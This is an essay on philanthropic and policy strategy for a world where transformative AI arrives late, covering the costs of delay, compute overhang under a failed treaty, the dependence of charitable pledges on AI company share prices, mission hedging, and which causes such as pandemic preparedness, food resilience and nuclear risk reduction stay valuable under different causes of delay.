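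Work to improve a future without takeover probably has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away, mainly because humanity is then more likely to avoid takeover and so benefit from the work. Forethought is unsure whether such work would achieve more by then, or less. People would understand the problems better, but those now working on them would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI.

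These findings compare scenarios but do not estimate how likely each one is. METR's later evidence that AI is speeding up AI research makes the early scenarios more probable, and that is a reason to give them more attention even where leverage is lower.

### How long it is worth waiting

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI can be delayed too long. He worries far more about AI over the next five years than about nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling birth rates or failing politics. But as safety research continues, the risk from AI falls while the other dangers grow, until the two are equal. He thinks that point is decades away, not centuries.

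In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) makes a similar argument with rough numbers. He assumes a 0.1 percent chance each year of a non-AI catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's future, which most nuclear wars or pandemics would not do. If safe superintelligence would remove that danger, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks safety researchers could easily achieve that each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

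The comparison can be written as a formula. If *h* is the yearly chance of another such catastrophe, and *P* is the chance that AI destroys the future if people build it after *t* years, then:

chance of a good outcome = (1 − h)^t × (1 − P)

Waiting another year helps if it lowers *P* by more than about *h* × (1 − *P*). The next table shows the best number of years to wait if *P* starts at 20 percent, an invented figure.

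| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Other risk 0.1% a year | Other risk 0.5% a year | Other risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of its current level | 60 | 11 | 0 |
| 10% of its current level | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| 25% of its current level | 14 | 9 | 6 |

A long wait makes sense only if AI safety improves slowly and the rest of the world is fairly safe. If safety improves quickly, there is soon little risk left to remove. A delay that made the world more dangerous, perhaps by giving more people access to AI that can help design pathogens, would therefore reduce how long it is worth waiting.

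Bostrom arrives at much shorter delays, usually under ten years, because he counts only people alive today. He estimates that they have about 40 years left on average, but could live about 1,400 if superintelligence cured aging. By those estimates, launching it immediately would give them a longer life expectancy than never building it, even at a 96 percent risk of killing everyone. Carlsmith gives future generations great weight, so he would wait longer. Both calculations assume that the delay causes no new problems, and whether that is true depends on what caused the delay.

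### If a treaty fails

A treaty that slows AI could make the eventual takeoff faster. Under Plan A, the proposed US-China deal, developers would hold back software from about 2030 but keep building data centers. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's stock of compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

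If the treaty collapsed in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks, or less than a day if the collapse came in 2040. Developers could also start using algorithms that the treaty had banned, and more countries would have enough chips to try.

A reader of Forethought's essay objected that more chips cannot speed up some steps, such as an experiment that takes a week to give a result. The figure of less than a day is therefore hard to believe, but even a tenfold speedup would squeeze a year of progress into about five weeks. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found that sudden catch-up after a halt was uncommon, which offers some reassurance, but Plan A would keep adding chips throughout the slowdown.

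Plan A relies on each government's threat to destroy the other's new data centers, but Forethought doubts that either would carry it out. If the US cheated, China would have to choose between racing and destroying both countries' new data centers, along with the factories and robots that could replace them. Destroying all of this would wreck most of the physical economy. It would also weaken China relative to the US, since China's compute would fall from more than half of the US's to a tenth.

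Governments could instead stop building chips and let software improve slowly, so no stockpile would form. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that do not. Forethought leans toward starting with limits on chips, because allowing more data centers later would be much easier than destroying existing ones.

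The world would be much safer under a treaty that held, since researchers could test each new model before developers built the next. But Carlsmith worries that enforcing the treaty could concentrate power, particularly if governments combined all AI development in a single project.

### After a war or a catastrophe

A war over Taiwan would leave few chips to run a fast takeoff. If the AI Futures Project's estimate for adding compute also holds for removing it, a tenth of the compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times slower. That protection would weaken as new chip factories opened, and the countries that owned them would have just fought each other.

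Carlsmith shows why trust matters with an example in which the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. The country should go slowly if it expects its rival to, because racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, but it should race if it expects its rival to race. After a war, each government would have good reason to expect the other to race, so both might race even if both would prefer that they go slowly.

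A nuclear war or severe pandemic could do deeper damage. Forethought warns that a catastrophe killing billions could leave survivors less democratic, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas. They might have decades to prepare for transformative AI, but fewer institutions able to prepare well.

### After a crash or a plateau

A crash would give the world more time to prepare, but people would use little of it because safety teams would shrink and officials would lose interest. If investment then returned quickly, AI progress could recover before anyone rebuilt those teams.

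During a plateau, people would keep using AI every day. By 2045, courts might have twenty years of cases about who pays when an AI makes a mistake, and governments might have learned to use AI to make better decisions. Criminals and propagandists would also have had time to practise using it. Forethought tentatively expects this wider use to do more good than harm. If slow adoption was the only thing holding AI back, people would also have gained their experience with systems much like the ones that finally transformed the economy.

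That experience would be less useful if the plateau had lasted because researchers lacked an important idea. A regulator who had spent fifteen years learning how language models fail might misjudge a system that learned in some other way, and might have only months to notice the difference.

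## Whether money for other causes would fall with AI company valuations

By the end of 2026, donors had promised charities hundreds of billions of dollars in AI company shares, whose price depends partly on how soon investors expect AI to transform the economy. If transformative AI arrived late, those shares could lose value, leaving much less funding for projects that would have plenty of time to be useful, such as vaccine factories and research institutes.

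### What donors have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledge at about $38 billion in early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put it at $112 billion in November, when the company went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

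About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares. The company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for every share pledged by newer staff. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion and the company will add $53 billion.

Anthropic has also announced its own giving fund, which starts with 5 percent of the company's shares (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a baseline, so a boom would raise the value of the fund's shares and could also bring it more of them.

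The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26 percent of the company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values this stake at about $130 billion. That implies OpenAI is worth $500 billion, its valuation in October 2025, so the figure may be out of date.

Some earlier AI investors were already large donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in it. He is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

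Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to charitable giving. That would add about 6 percent to the $617 billion Americans gave in 2025. But much of the money would probably go to a few small fields, such as AI safety, global health and animal welfare. Even at its February value, the founders' pledge was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away.

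### Promises that donors can still withdraw

The table values Anthropic's shares at the listing price of $83.

| Commitment | Value | After a 60% fall | Can the giver back out? | When the shares can be sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | $45 billion | Yes | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Employee pledges and company match | $66 billion | $27 billion | Not after a charity receives the shares | Mostly from spring 2027 |
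| Anthropic's fund | $70 billion | $28 billion | Anthropic owns the fund | No timetable announced |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion | $52 billion | The foundation already owns the shares | OpenAI had not yet listed in October |

The founders' pledges are the largest Anthropic commitment and the least certain. The company's listing documents call them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. Founders and employees may be able to sell shares somewhat earlier than the table shows, because the restrictions can end once Anthropic has reported certain quarterly results in 2027.

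Even an irrevocable gift may take years to reach anyone who needs it. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants later. Canelakes points out that these funds have no annual payout requirement. Anthropic set up its own fund as an ordinary company that it owns, so the fund is exempt from the minimum yearly spending that US law requires of private foundations.

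### A 60 percent fall

The value of the pledges has already swung widely. Sataua's *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026) reports that the founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, so their 80% pledge covers about 1.35 billion. In the week after the listing, the price fell as low as $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The latest closing price, from early December, is $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Between that low and the latest close, the pledge rose from about $100 billion to $162 billion in less than two weeks.

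Suppose the price falls 60 percent from the listing price, to about $33. The founders' pledge would then be worth:

$112 billion × (1 − 0.6) = $44.8 billion

If the founders gave away 5 percent of the money each year, annual giving would start at $2.2 billion instead of $5.6 billion. That is a large loss, but $45 billion is still more than the pledge was worth in February 2026. The damage would depend on how much charities had expanded in expectation of the larger sum.

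Charities could not collect the full quoted value of the pledged shares in any case. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares in its record public offering, fewer than the founders have pledged. Selling all the pledged shares at once would drive the price down, so the founders would have to spread the sales over years and risk a crash in the meantime.

Selling gradually still helps. If the founders sold a fifth of the pledged shares each November from 2027, at the listing price, they would have raised $67 billion by the end of 2029. A 60 percent crash in early 2030 would cut the value of the remaining shares from $45 billion to $18 billion, leaving $85 billion in total, nearly twice as much as if they had sold nothing.

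### What happened to FTX's grantees

In 2022, many charities lost a major donor in less than two weeks. Sam Bankman-Fried had promised to give away most of the fortune he made from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. His foundation opened the Future Fund that February and by September had committed about $160 million, mostly for work on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's future. In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried had been using customers' money and later went to prison for fraud.

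The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. Some grantees had already hired people or left other jobs. The managers of the bankruptcy also tried to recover money that grantees had already received, to repay FTX's customers. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, agreed to repay about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX that year.

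Other donors could not easily fill the gap because they were losing money too. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell 64 percent in 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for work on the long-term future after FTX failed. Earlier that year, after its assets lost value, it had cut its tentative plan for giving to charities recommended by GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. GiveWell's recommendations include malaria nets and vaccines for children, so the losses reached causes with no connection to cryptocurrency or AI.

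A crash in AI shares would differ from FTX's collapse because grantees would keep what they had already received, though they would lose future grants. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Anthropic also has paying customers, so its shares would probably keep some value.

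Kaufman's plans suggest another way a crash could hurt charities. He expects Anthropic's employees to give large sums soon, so he argues that smaller donors can do more good by giving before that money arrives. If many donors follow this advice and a crash then wipes out the larger gifts, charities will have grown to handle money that never comes, and their earlier supporters will have already given away their savings.

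METR is partly protected because it refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. But after a crash, it would compete for the remaining donors with every organization that had relied on AI money.

### The money under each cause of delay

A financial crash would do the most direct damage. If it came before late 2027, the founders would still be unable to sell most of their shares. A charity with a broader mix of investments would lose less. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that in the autumn sell-off, Nvidia had fallen 47.5 percent by November 20, while the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6 percent. But broad funds hold more AI shares than they used to, and *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) reports that Anthropic is about to join the Nasdaq-100, which many funds track.

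AI companies' valuations do not always rise and fall together. Anthropic's shares reached their record in the same week that Xinhua reported that OpenAI's revenue was flat and the response to its latest model was muted. If one company takes customers from the other, the total money available for charity may not change much, but a different group of donors will decide where it goes.

A plateau could shrink these donations even if AI companies stayed profitable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. That is about $7.4 billion of operating profit a year, so investors at the listing were paying roughly 200 times annual profit and must have expected profits to grow enormously. If profits instead levelled off at $24 billion, more than three times the current pace, and investors paid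 25 times profit, a more ordinary multiple for a large company, Anthropic would be worth $600 billion. That is 60 percent less than at the listing, a loss that could be as large for its donors as one from a crash.

Anthropic's contracts to buy computing power add to the risk. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing and raised about $94 billion more in the offering. If its revenue stopped growing, it might have to renegotiate the contracts or sell new shares at a low price.

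A chip shortage could increase earnings for chipmakers and power plant owners, while AI developers paid higher prices. If transformative AI were instead delayed because researchers lacked an important idea, developers would eventually buy fewer chips, and shares across the industry would probably fall.

A pause could raise or lower valuations. If a treaty stopped research on more capable AI, a developer like the one in Larsen and Dean's example could cut its largest expense and keep selling its existing models. That might make it very profitable for a few years. But rivals could also catch up to the permitted limit, and free models only months behind would then be nearly as good as the paid ones. Prices might fall until nobody made much profit. Pacing would hurt valuations less than a halt because customers would still have a reason to pay for each new model.

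A war over Taiwan would hit almost every asset at once. Bloomberg Economics expects such a war to cut world output by nearly a tenth, so selling AI shares to buy a broad index fund would protect a charity much less than it would in an ordinary crash. Investors might also lose any assets they held in an enemy country. AI developers with large stocks of working chips might even lose less value than carmakers or phone companies. After a full nuclear war, an endowment's mix of shares would hardly matter.

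### Mission hedging

A funder can partly choose, through its investments, in which futures it will have more money. Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value in the worlds where one's cause most needs money. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran set out the idea in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). For example, a foundation that fights climate change might buy oil shares so that it has more to spend if the world burns more oil than expected. Mission-correlated investing is a broader term that also covers investing for futures where money does more good because a new opportunity has appeared, such as a new vaccine that needs a factory.

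The basic condition takes two quantities. Let *m* be the good that one extra dollar does for the cause, and let *R* be how much more an asset earns than a safe investment. Both differ from one future to another. Moving a dollar into the asset is worthwhile if the average of *m* × *R* over all possible futures is above zero:

average of m × R = (average m) × (average R) + covariance of m and R

A funder should hold more of an asset that tends to do well when money is most useful to its cause (a positive covariance), and less of one that tends to do badly then (a negative covariance).

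A hypothetical fund has $100 million and faces two equally likely futures. AI shares gain 120 percent if AI arrives early and lose 60 percent if it arrives late, so they gain 30 percent on average, while cash gains nothing. The table shows how much good the fund would do on average, in millions of units.

| Good done by a dollar | All in cash | All in AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units if AI is early, 1 if late | 200 | 350 |
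| 1 unit either way | 100 | 130 |
| 1 unit if AI is early, 3 if late | 200 | 170 |

The top row might describe work to prevent an AI takeover, which Forethought thinks has the most leverage if AI research is automated within ten years. AI shares are a good hedge for this work because they pay off when it is most urgent. The bottom row might describe a vaccine plant that opens in 2041. AI shares have a much higher average return than cash, but cash does more good for the plant because the shares lose value in the futures where the plant matters most. With these returns, cash is better whenever a dollar does more than twice as much good in the late future as in the early one.

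This reasoning depends on AI shares falling if AI is late, which is less certain if the delay comes from a pause or a chip shortage than if it follows a crash. A funder who expects a chip shortage to be the main cause of delay might sensibly hold shares in chipmakers.

The value of a donation also depends on how much other donors can give. During an AI boom, Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation would have hundreds of billions of dollars to give, so an extra dollar for AI safety would do less good than it does now. After a crash, these donors would find it much harder to replace that dollar. A small foundation that supports the same causes therefore has reason to keep a smaller proportion of its assets in AI shares than they do, even if it funds only AI safety.

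### Returns, taxes and time

Selling AI shares early has meant missing very large gains. FTX had bought a stake in Anthropic, and in 2024 the managers of its bankruptcy sold it for about $1.3 billion, when the company was worth less than $20 billion. By the listing, Anthropic was worth about 80 times as much. Many employees seem to expect further gains. Transformer reports that in early 2026 buyers were struggling to find staff willing to sell. But past returns are a poor guide to future ones, because another 80-fold rise would make Anthropic worth $120 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year.

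Taxes are another reason to wait. A founder in California who sold shares to buy something safer would owe about 37 percent of the gain in federal and state tax. Judged only by the average outcome, paying that tax to avoid a possible 60 percent fall makes sense only if the chance of the fall is above 62 percent. Donors can avoid the tax by giving the shares to a charity or donor-advised fund, which can then sell them and buy bonds, but the donors can no longer take the money back. Founders would not have to give up control of Anthropic, since Sataua explains that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling share votes.

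The tax argument is therefore strong for people who want to keep their options open but weak for those who have firmly decided to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that already owns its shares, so avoiding a large tax bill is not a good reason for it to keep nearly all its assets in one company.

Money from AI shares held as a hedge for early arrival may come too late to spend. Anthropic's founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their shares, and Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. That would leave about 13 months to choose projects, hire people and get results. Gains that came after the takeoff could not pay for preparations, and a government might tax or seize them.

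Donors who expect AI early need to sell their shares soon enough to spend the money, while those who care most about late arrival need to sell before investors lose confidence. It therefore makes sense for both groups to sell a substantial part of their shares in the first few years after they are allowed to.

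## Which long-horizon investments keep their value under each cause of delay

Donors who sell their AI shares in time still have to decide what to fund. If transformative AI comes after 2040, a project begun in 2026 has at least 14 years to produce results, but how much good it does depends on what caused the delay. Some investments need working trade or friendly governments, while others are useful mainly when trade has broken down and governments are no longer friendly.

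### Pandemics and clinics

*Closing the Deal* (2025), a report on pandemic funding by the G20 High Level Independent Panel, cites a conservative estimate that future pandemics will cost the world an average of more than $700 billion a year. The panel asks for at least $15 billion a year for shared defenses such as surveillance and vaccine research. Spending $15 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut those losses by a little over 2 percent. A pandemic can start in any year, so if transformative AI arrives late, there are more years in which the spending might pay off.

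Pandemic preparedness is nearly the "no-regrets investment" the panel calls it, but its value varies with the cause of delay. In low-income countries, foreign donors and lenders funded 78 percent of pandemic preparedness spending in 2022. Aid was already falling in 2025, and a financial crash that delayed AI would cut it further, so the remaining money would be badly needed.

A war over Taiwan would have mixed effects on biosecurity investments. The panel wants richer countries to spend 0.5 to 1 percent of their defense budgets on biosecurity, about $12 to $25 billion a year, and a war would make those budgets larger. But scientists can't easily design a vaccine if another country is withholding the germ's samples and genetic sequence. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments still have no agreed system for sharing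 dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that result, and now aim to finish one by May 2027. Governments agree more easily on broad statements, and Fletcher (2026), in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*, expected a political declaration to pass. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) warns that if trust keeps breaking down, every country will be more exposed to the next pandemic.

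Equipment depends less on trust. The panel recommends a factory for protective equipment in each region and stockpiles that include elastomeric respirators, which are rubber masks that people can clean and reuse. A stockpile of these masks would keep its value in nearly every scenario where transformative AI arrives late, because nurses and power station workers could wear them even if trade had stopped.

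Health systems produce benefits sooner. A clinic treats patients from its first year, and malaria nets last only about three years, so a funder can decide whether to buy more nets without forecasting AI. Training nurses or building a network of laboratories takes longer. Poor countries still have much of this to build, since in 2022 they spent about $3.50 per person on pandemic preparedness, compared with $122 in rich countries.

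War and collapse would also change which health projects work. Nearly all preparedness money goes through governments, but in 2024 about 210 million people lived in areas that armed groups controlled or contested. A large war would probably create more such areas, and a charity that worked through local organizations would lose less than one that relied on a health ministry.

### Nuclear war and food

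Each extra year before transformative AI is another year in which a nuclear war could happen, and few donors pay for work to prevent one. In January 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York, one of the main funders, gave 20 organizations a total of $8.2 million (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026). Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes a joint effort by several funders whose first round drew nearly 500 applications. The funders found more than $68 million of promising proposals and awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of that amount.

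In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, a major donor to the field, announced that it would leave after a final $30 million project. Toma (2022) expected new donors to reduce the funding gap to about $5 million a year, but argued that the field would be neglected even if the gap were filled. If a crash drove out other donors, those who stayed could easily find good projects to fund.

However, only governments can limit their arsenals. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing New START's limits after the treaty expired. In November he met the presidents of China and Russia in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the three countries have held one with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

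Nuclear risk reduction would gain most from a delay caused by a US-China treaty on AI, because the two governments would already be inspecting each other's facilities. It would be needed more after a war over Taiwan, but the governments would trust each other much less. A frightening crisis can still lead rivals to cooperate. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a test ban in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

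Food resilience, meaning plans and technologies for feeding people when normal farming fails, does little good unless a catastrophe occurs. *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2017) uses a 0.3 percent yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 20 percent chance that such a war would cause mass starvation in the US by blocking the sun. Together these imply a 0.06 percent chance of such starvation each year, or about 0.8 percent by 2040. But *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2016) estimates that losing even 10 percent of the world's agriculture could lead to about 500 million deaths.

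The first steps are cheap. According to the *2023 ALLFED Marginal Funding Appeal*, from a nonprofit that studies food in disasters, a basic regional plan costs about $10,000 and a detailed one about $100,000. Demonstrating a technology, such as a machine for twisting the ropes on which seaweed grows, costs about $200,000.

Those ropes could save many lives. *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024) found that tropical seaweed could reach the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months, counting its use as animal feed and fuel. The main limit was how fast people could build the farms. Stored food would run out within months, so many people could die if construction were delayed. Hinge, Grilo and colleagues (2025), in *Seaweed cultivation*, put the cost in a severe nuclear winter at $400 to $450 per dry tonne, more than seaweed costs now.

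Some other emergency foods, such as protein from bacteria that live on natural gas, depend on industry that the same war might destroy. These foods would be most useful after a regional war that dimmed the sun but left most factories standing. After a full-scale war between the US and Russia, simple greenhouses and seaweed grown on ropes would be more reliable.

### Clean energy and farmed animals

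Most of the cost of a solar or wind farm comes before it sells any power, so the price of that power depends heavily on interest rates. If a developer borrows the full cost and repays it over 25 years, raising the rate from 5 to 9 percent increases the annual payment by about 43 percent. Higher rates affect a gas plant less because much of its cost is fuel. A credit squeeze would hurt clean energy more than gas, and a crash might also bankrupt the data centers that had agreed to buy the power.

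If an electricity shortage delayed AI, data centers would compete for every new power plant, and private investors would pay for much of what donors want built. Donors could then do more good by helping to get transmission lines approved than by subsidizing the plants. If AI was late because researchers were missing an idea, clean energy would be worth about as much as it is now, since the world would still have to cut emissions.

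China makes most of the world's solar panels, so a war over Taiwan would make new ones scarce elsewhere. Panels already on roofs would keep working when fuel shipments stopped, so the risk of war is a reason to install them early. In a nuclear winter, the panels would produce less power just when people needed it for water pumps.

Work for farmed animals includes both quick and slow projects. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* gives the example of the Shrimp Welfare Project, which supplies producers with equipment to stun shrimp before slaughter. The shrimp benefit as soon as a producer uses it. Changes that require a supplier to breed different chickens take longer. Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, is on sale only in tiny amounts and would probably need many more years.

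A long plateau would give cultivated meat time to become cheaper and animal welfare campaigners time to change laws. A crash would threaten cultivated meat companies more than the campaigns, because the companies need investors to pay for factories. After a war that disrupted food imports, voters and governments would probably care more about the food supply than about how chickens were treated, and governments might suspend welfare rules that took decades to win.

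### Democracy and the study of AI

Work on institutions grows more valuable with time because people can build on earlier progress. Forethought points out that helping someone win a state or junior national office makes more sense if AI is ten or twenty years away, because the politician has time to move into more influential jobs. Movements can also grow over time. Ord's essay for Forethought mentions that in 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members.

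Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, to which that group belongs, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, it would be 4 to 28 times as large after 15 years. But a movement can also lose its funding or sense of purpose, and a crash could cause both.

Support for courts, legislatures and a free press would matter most where the cause of delay concentrated power. Under a halt, officials would decide who may use large amounts of compute. During a war, leaders might claim emergency powers and keep them, but donors can do less then because a government may treat criticism as disloyalty. After a collapse, strong institutions might also speed up recovery, and they account for most of the speedup in Rodriguez's estimates.

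The value of AI safety and governance research depends strongly on the cause of the delay. Under a halt, the purpose of waiting would be to give this research time. After a crash, the field would lose many of its donors, but a funder who still had money could keep experienced teams together. If AI was late because a key idea was missing, years of work on language models might not apply to whatever replaced them. Research on how to inspect data centers or assign legal responsibility would probably carry over better.

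Forethought thinks that building an AI safety community in China is more valuable on longer timelines, because the work takes years and Chinese companies are more likely to be leading AI development by then. A war over Taiwan could quickly undo that work, because researchers on both sides would lose contact and those with foreign friends might come under suspicion. The project could therefore be among the best investments if a plateau or a treaty delayed AI, but among the worst if a war did.

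### How each investment fares

In the next table, "up" means a dollar does more good than it would in a calm world, much like 2026, where AI arrives late, and "down" means it does less. The restraint column assumes a lasting halt, since milder restraint rarely makes AI late.

| Investment | Slow adoption | Shortage | Financial crash | Deliberate restraint | War over Taiwan | Pandemic or nuclear war |
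|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness | Up: criminals adopt AI before hospitals do | Same: the threat remains | Up: aid and budgets shrink | Same: old models can still help attackers | Mixed: more defense money, less sharing | Up: protects essential workers |
| Nuclear risk reduction | Same: the danger continues | Same: the danger continues | Up: few donors remain | Up: rivals already cooperate | Mixed: more danger, less trust | Down: mostly too late |
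| Food resilience | Same: useful only in a disaster | Same: useful only in a disaster | Same: harvests are normal | Same: harvests are normal | Up: food trade may stop | Up sharply: people may starve |
| Clean energy | Same: emissions continue | Up if electricity is short | Down: loans cost more, buyers fail | Down slightly: fewer new data centers | Mixed: scarce panels, scarce fuel | Down: less sun, no spare parts |
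| Global health systems | Same: patients still need nurses | Up if chips are short: AI care stays expensive | Up: aid shrinks | Same: patients still need nurses | Mixed: more patients, fewer supplies | Mixed: vital while supplies last |
| Farmed-animal welfare | Same: time for new meats and laws | Same: little depends on chips | Mixed: fewer donors and investors | Same: time for new meats and laws | Down: food supply comes first | Down: survivors need calories |
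| Democratic institutions | Up: AI propaganda spreads early | Up if chips are short: their owners gain power | Mixed: anger may help reformers or extremists | Up: officials control compute | Mixed: emergency powers, little room for reform | Up: may speed recovery |
| AI safety and governance | Up: researchers learn from real use | Mixed: future AI may work differently | Up: other donors lose money | Up: the halt exists for this work | Down: secrecy and lost contacts | Down: few people left to do it |

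### Adding up the causes

A funder can combine the columns by weighting each one by its share of late futures:

value = sum over causes of P(cause | late) × (benefit per dollar under that cause)

The benefit per dollar depends partly on what other funders do. Suppose that each 1 percent increase in a field's budget does about the same amount of good, however large the budget is. An extra dollar then does twice as much good if the total budget halves. Low-income countries got 78 percent of their preparedness money from abroad. If foreign funders gave half as much and nobody made up the difference, total spending would fall to 61 percent of its old level, and an extra dollar would do about 64 percent more good.

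This rule fails when funders pay for things that depend on each other. If a charity buys diagnostic tests and the government can no longer pay the nurses who use them, each dollar the charity spends on tests does less good.

For example, a funder choosing between clinics and a food resilience program might picture one average late world, with somewhat tighter budgets, slightly less trade and normal harvests. In that world, a dollar does 10 units of good if it goes to clinics and 2 if it goes to food resilience, so clinics are the better choice.

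The table below shows six worlds separately. The likelihood of each cause is an illustrative share from the earlier calculation, and the benefits are also invented.

| Cause of delay | Share of late futures | Benefit per dollar, clinics | Benefit per dollar, food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 24% | 10 | 1 |
| Shortage | 30% | 10 | 1 |
| Financial crash | 12% | 15 | 1 |
| Deliberate restraint | 16% | 10 | 1 |
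| War over Taiwan | 12% | 8 | 10 |
| Pandemic or nuclear war | 6% | 3 | 150 |
| Weighted average | | 9.9 | 11.0 |

Food resilience now ranks first, and more than four fifths of its value comes from the last cause. The plans save many lives if harvests fail and go unused otherwise. The single average world hid this value because it turned a 6 percent chance of famine into a small food shortage.

However, this result is sensitive to the share of late futures that catastrophes account for. If that share is 5 percent instead of 6, with the other shares scaled up to match, clinics rank first again. If it is 29 percent, as it would be on the higher estimate of catastrophic risk, food resilience is more than five times as valuable as clinics.

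A funder rarely has to choose only one investment. The first $100,000 spent on food resilience could pay for a detailed plan for a whole region, while the same amount would barely add to a national health system's budget. The tenth plan for the same region would be worth much less than the first. A sensible funder might therefore pay for a few food plans and then spend most of its money on clinics, even if food resilience came first in the table.

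The sum also covers only late futures. To compare projects fully, a funder would multiply the result by the chance of late arrival and add whatever good the project does if AI comes early. Clinics do better in that case because they help patients in the first few years.

### Broad or targeted work

Some planners favor investments that would be useful whatever delays transformative AI. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, that officials can use to test which policies work across different futures. Respirators, clinics and disease surveillance do well on such a test.

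The best reason to favor broad work is that the shares are so uncertain. In the example, if the share of catastrophes could be anything from zero to 29 percent, clinics are worth between about 8 and 10 units per dollar, while food resilience is worth between about 2 and 45. A funder who buys clinics can therefore be fairly sure of doing a reasonable amount of good.

But requiring an investment to do well in every world would exclude food resilience, which has the higher average in this example. No investment in the table gains under all six causes. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from August 2026, lists choosing the plan that minimizes regret instead of the one that does the most good as a mistake. Minimizing regret makes sense for a family's savings, but less so for a donor who is one of thousands, because other donors can fund projects that do well in the cases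 where that donor's projects fail.

Other planners would pick one likely cause and prepare for it thoroughly. Someone who expects a treaty might spend ten years training inspectors and designing chips that report their location. Specializing can teach them things a generalist would miss, and if the treaty comes, governments will need those inspectors at once.

The drawback is that if restraint accounts for 16 percent of late futures, a project useful only under restraint has to do more than six times as much good in those futures to match a broad project's average. Even a project aimed at shortages, the most common cause in the example, would have to do more than three times as much. Some projects can do that, but a cause's likelihood is a poor guide to which ones. Few investments in the table gain much from shortages, and food resilience gets most of its value from the least common cause.

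Donors can also crowd into the same few projects. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* explains how this happens even if everyone's forecast is right. Suppose all funders agree that AI will probably come within ten years, and each funds the top few projects on the same list. Projects that help soon then get more money than they can use, while a project that would help in 30 years gets nothing. Funders could make the same mistake with causes of delay. If everyone funding late-world projects prepared for a plateau, nobody would prepare for a war, even though some of that work would be cheap and useful. Donors can avoid this by finding out what the others already fund.

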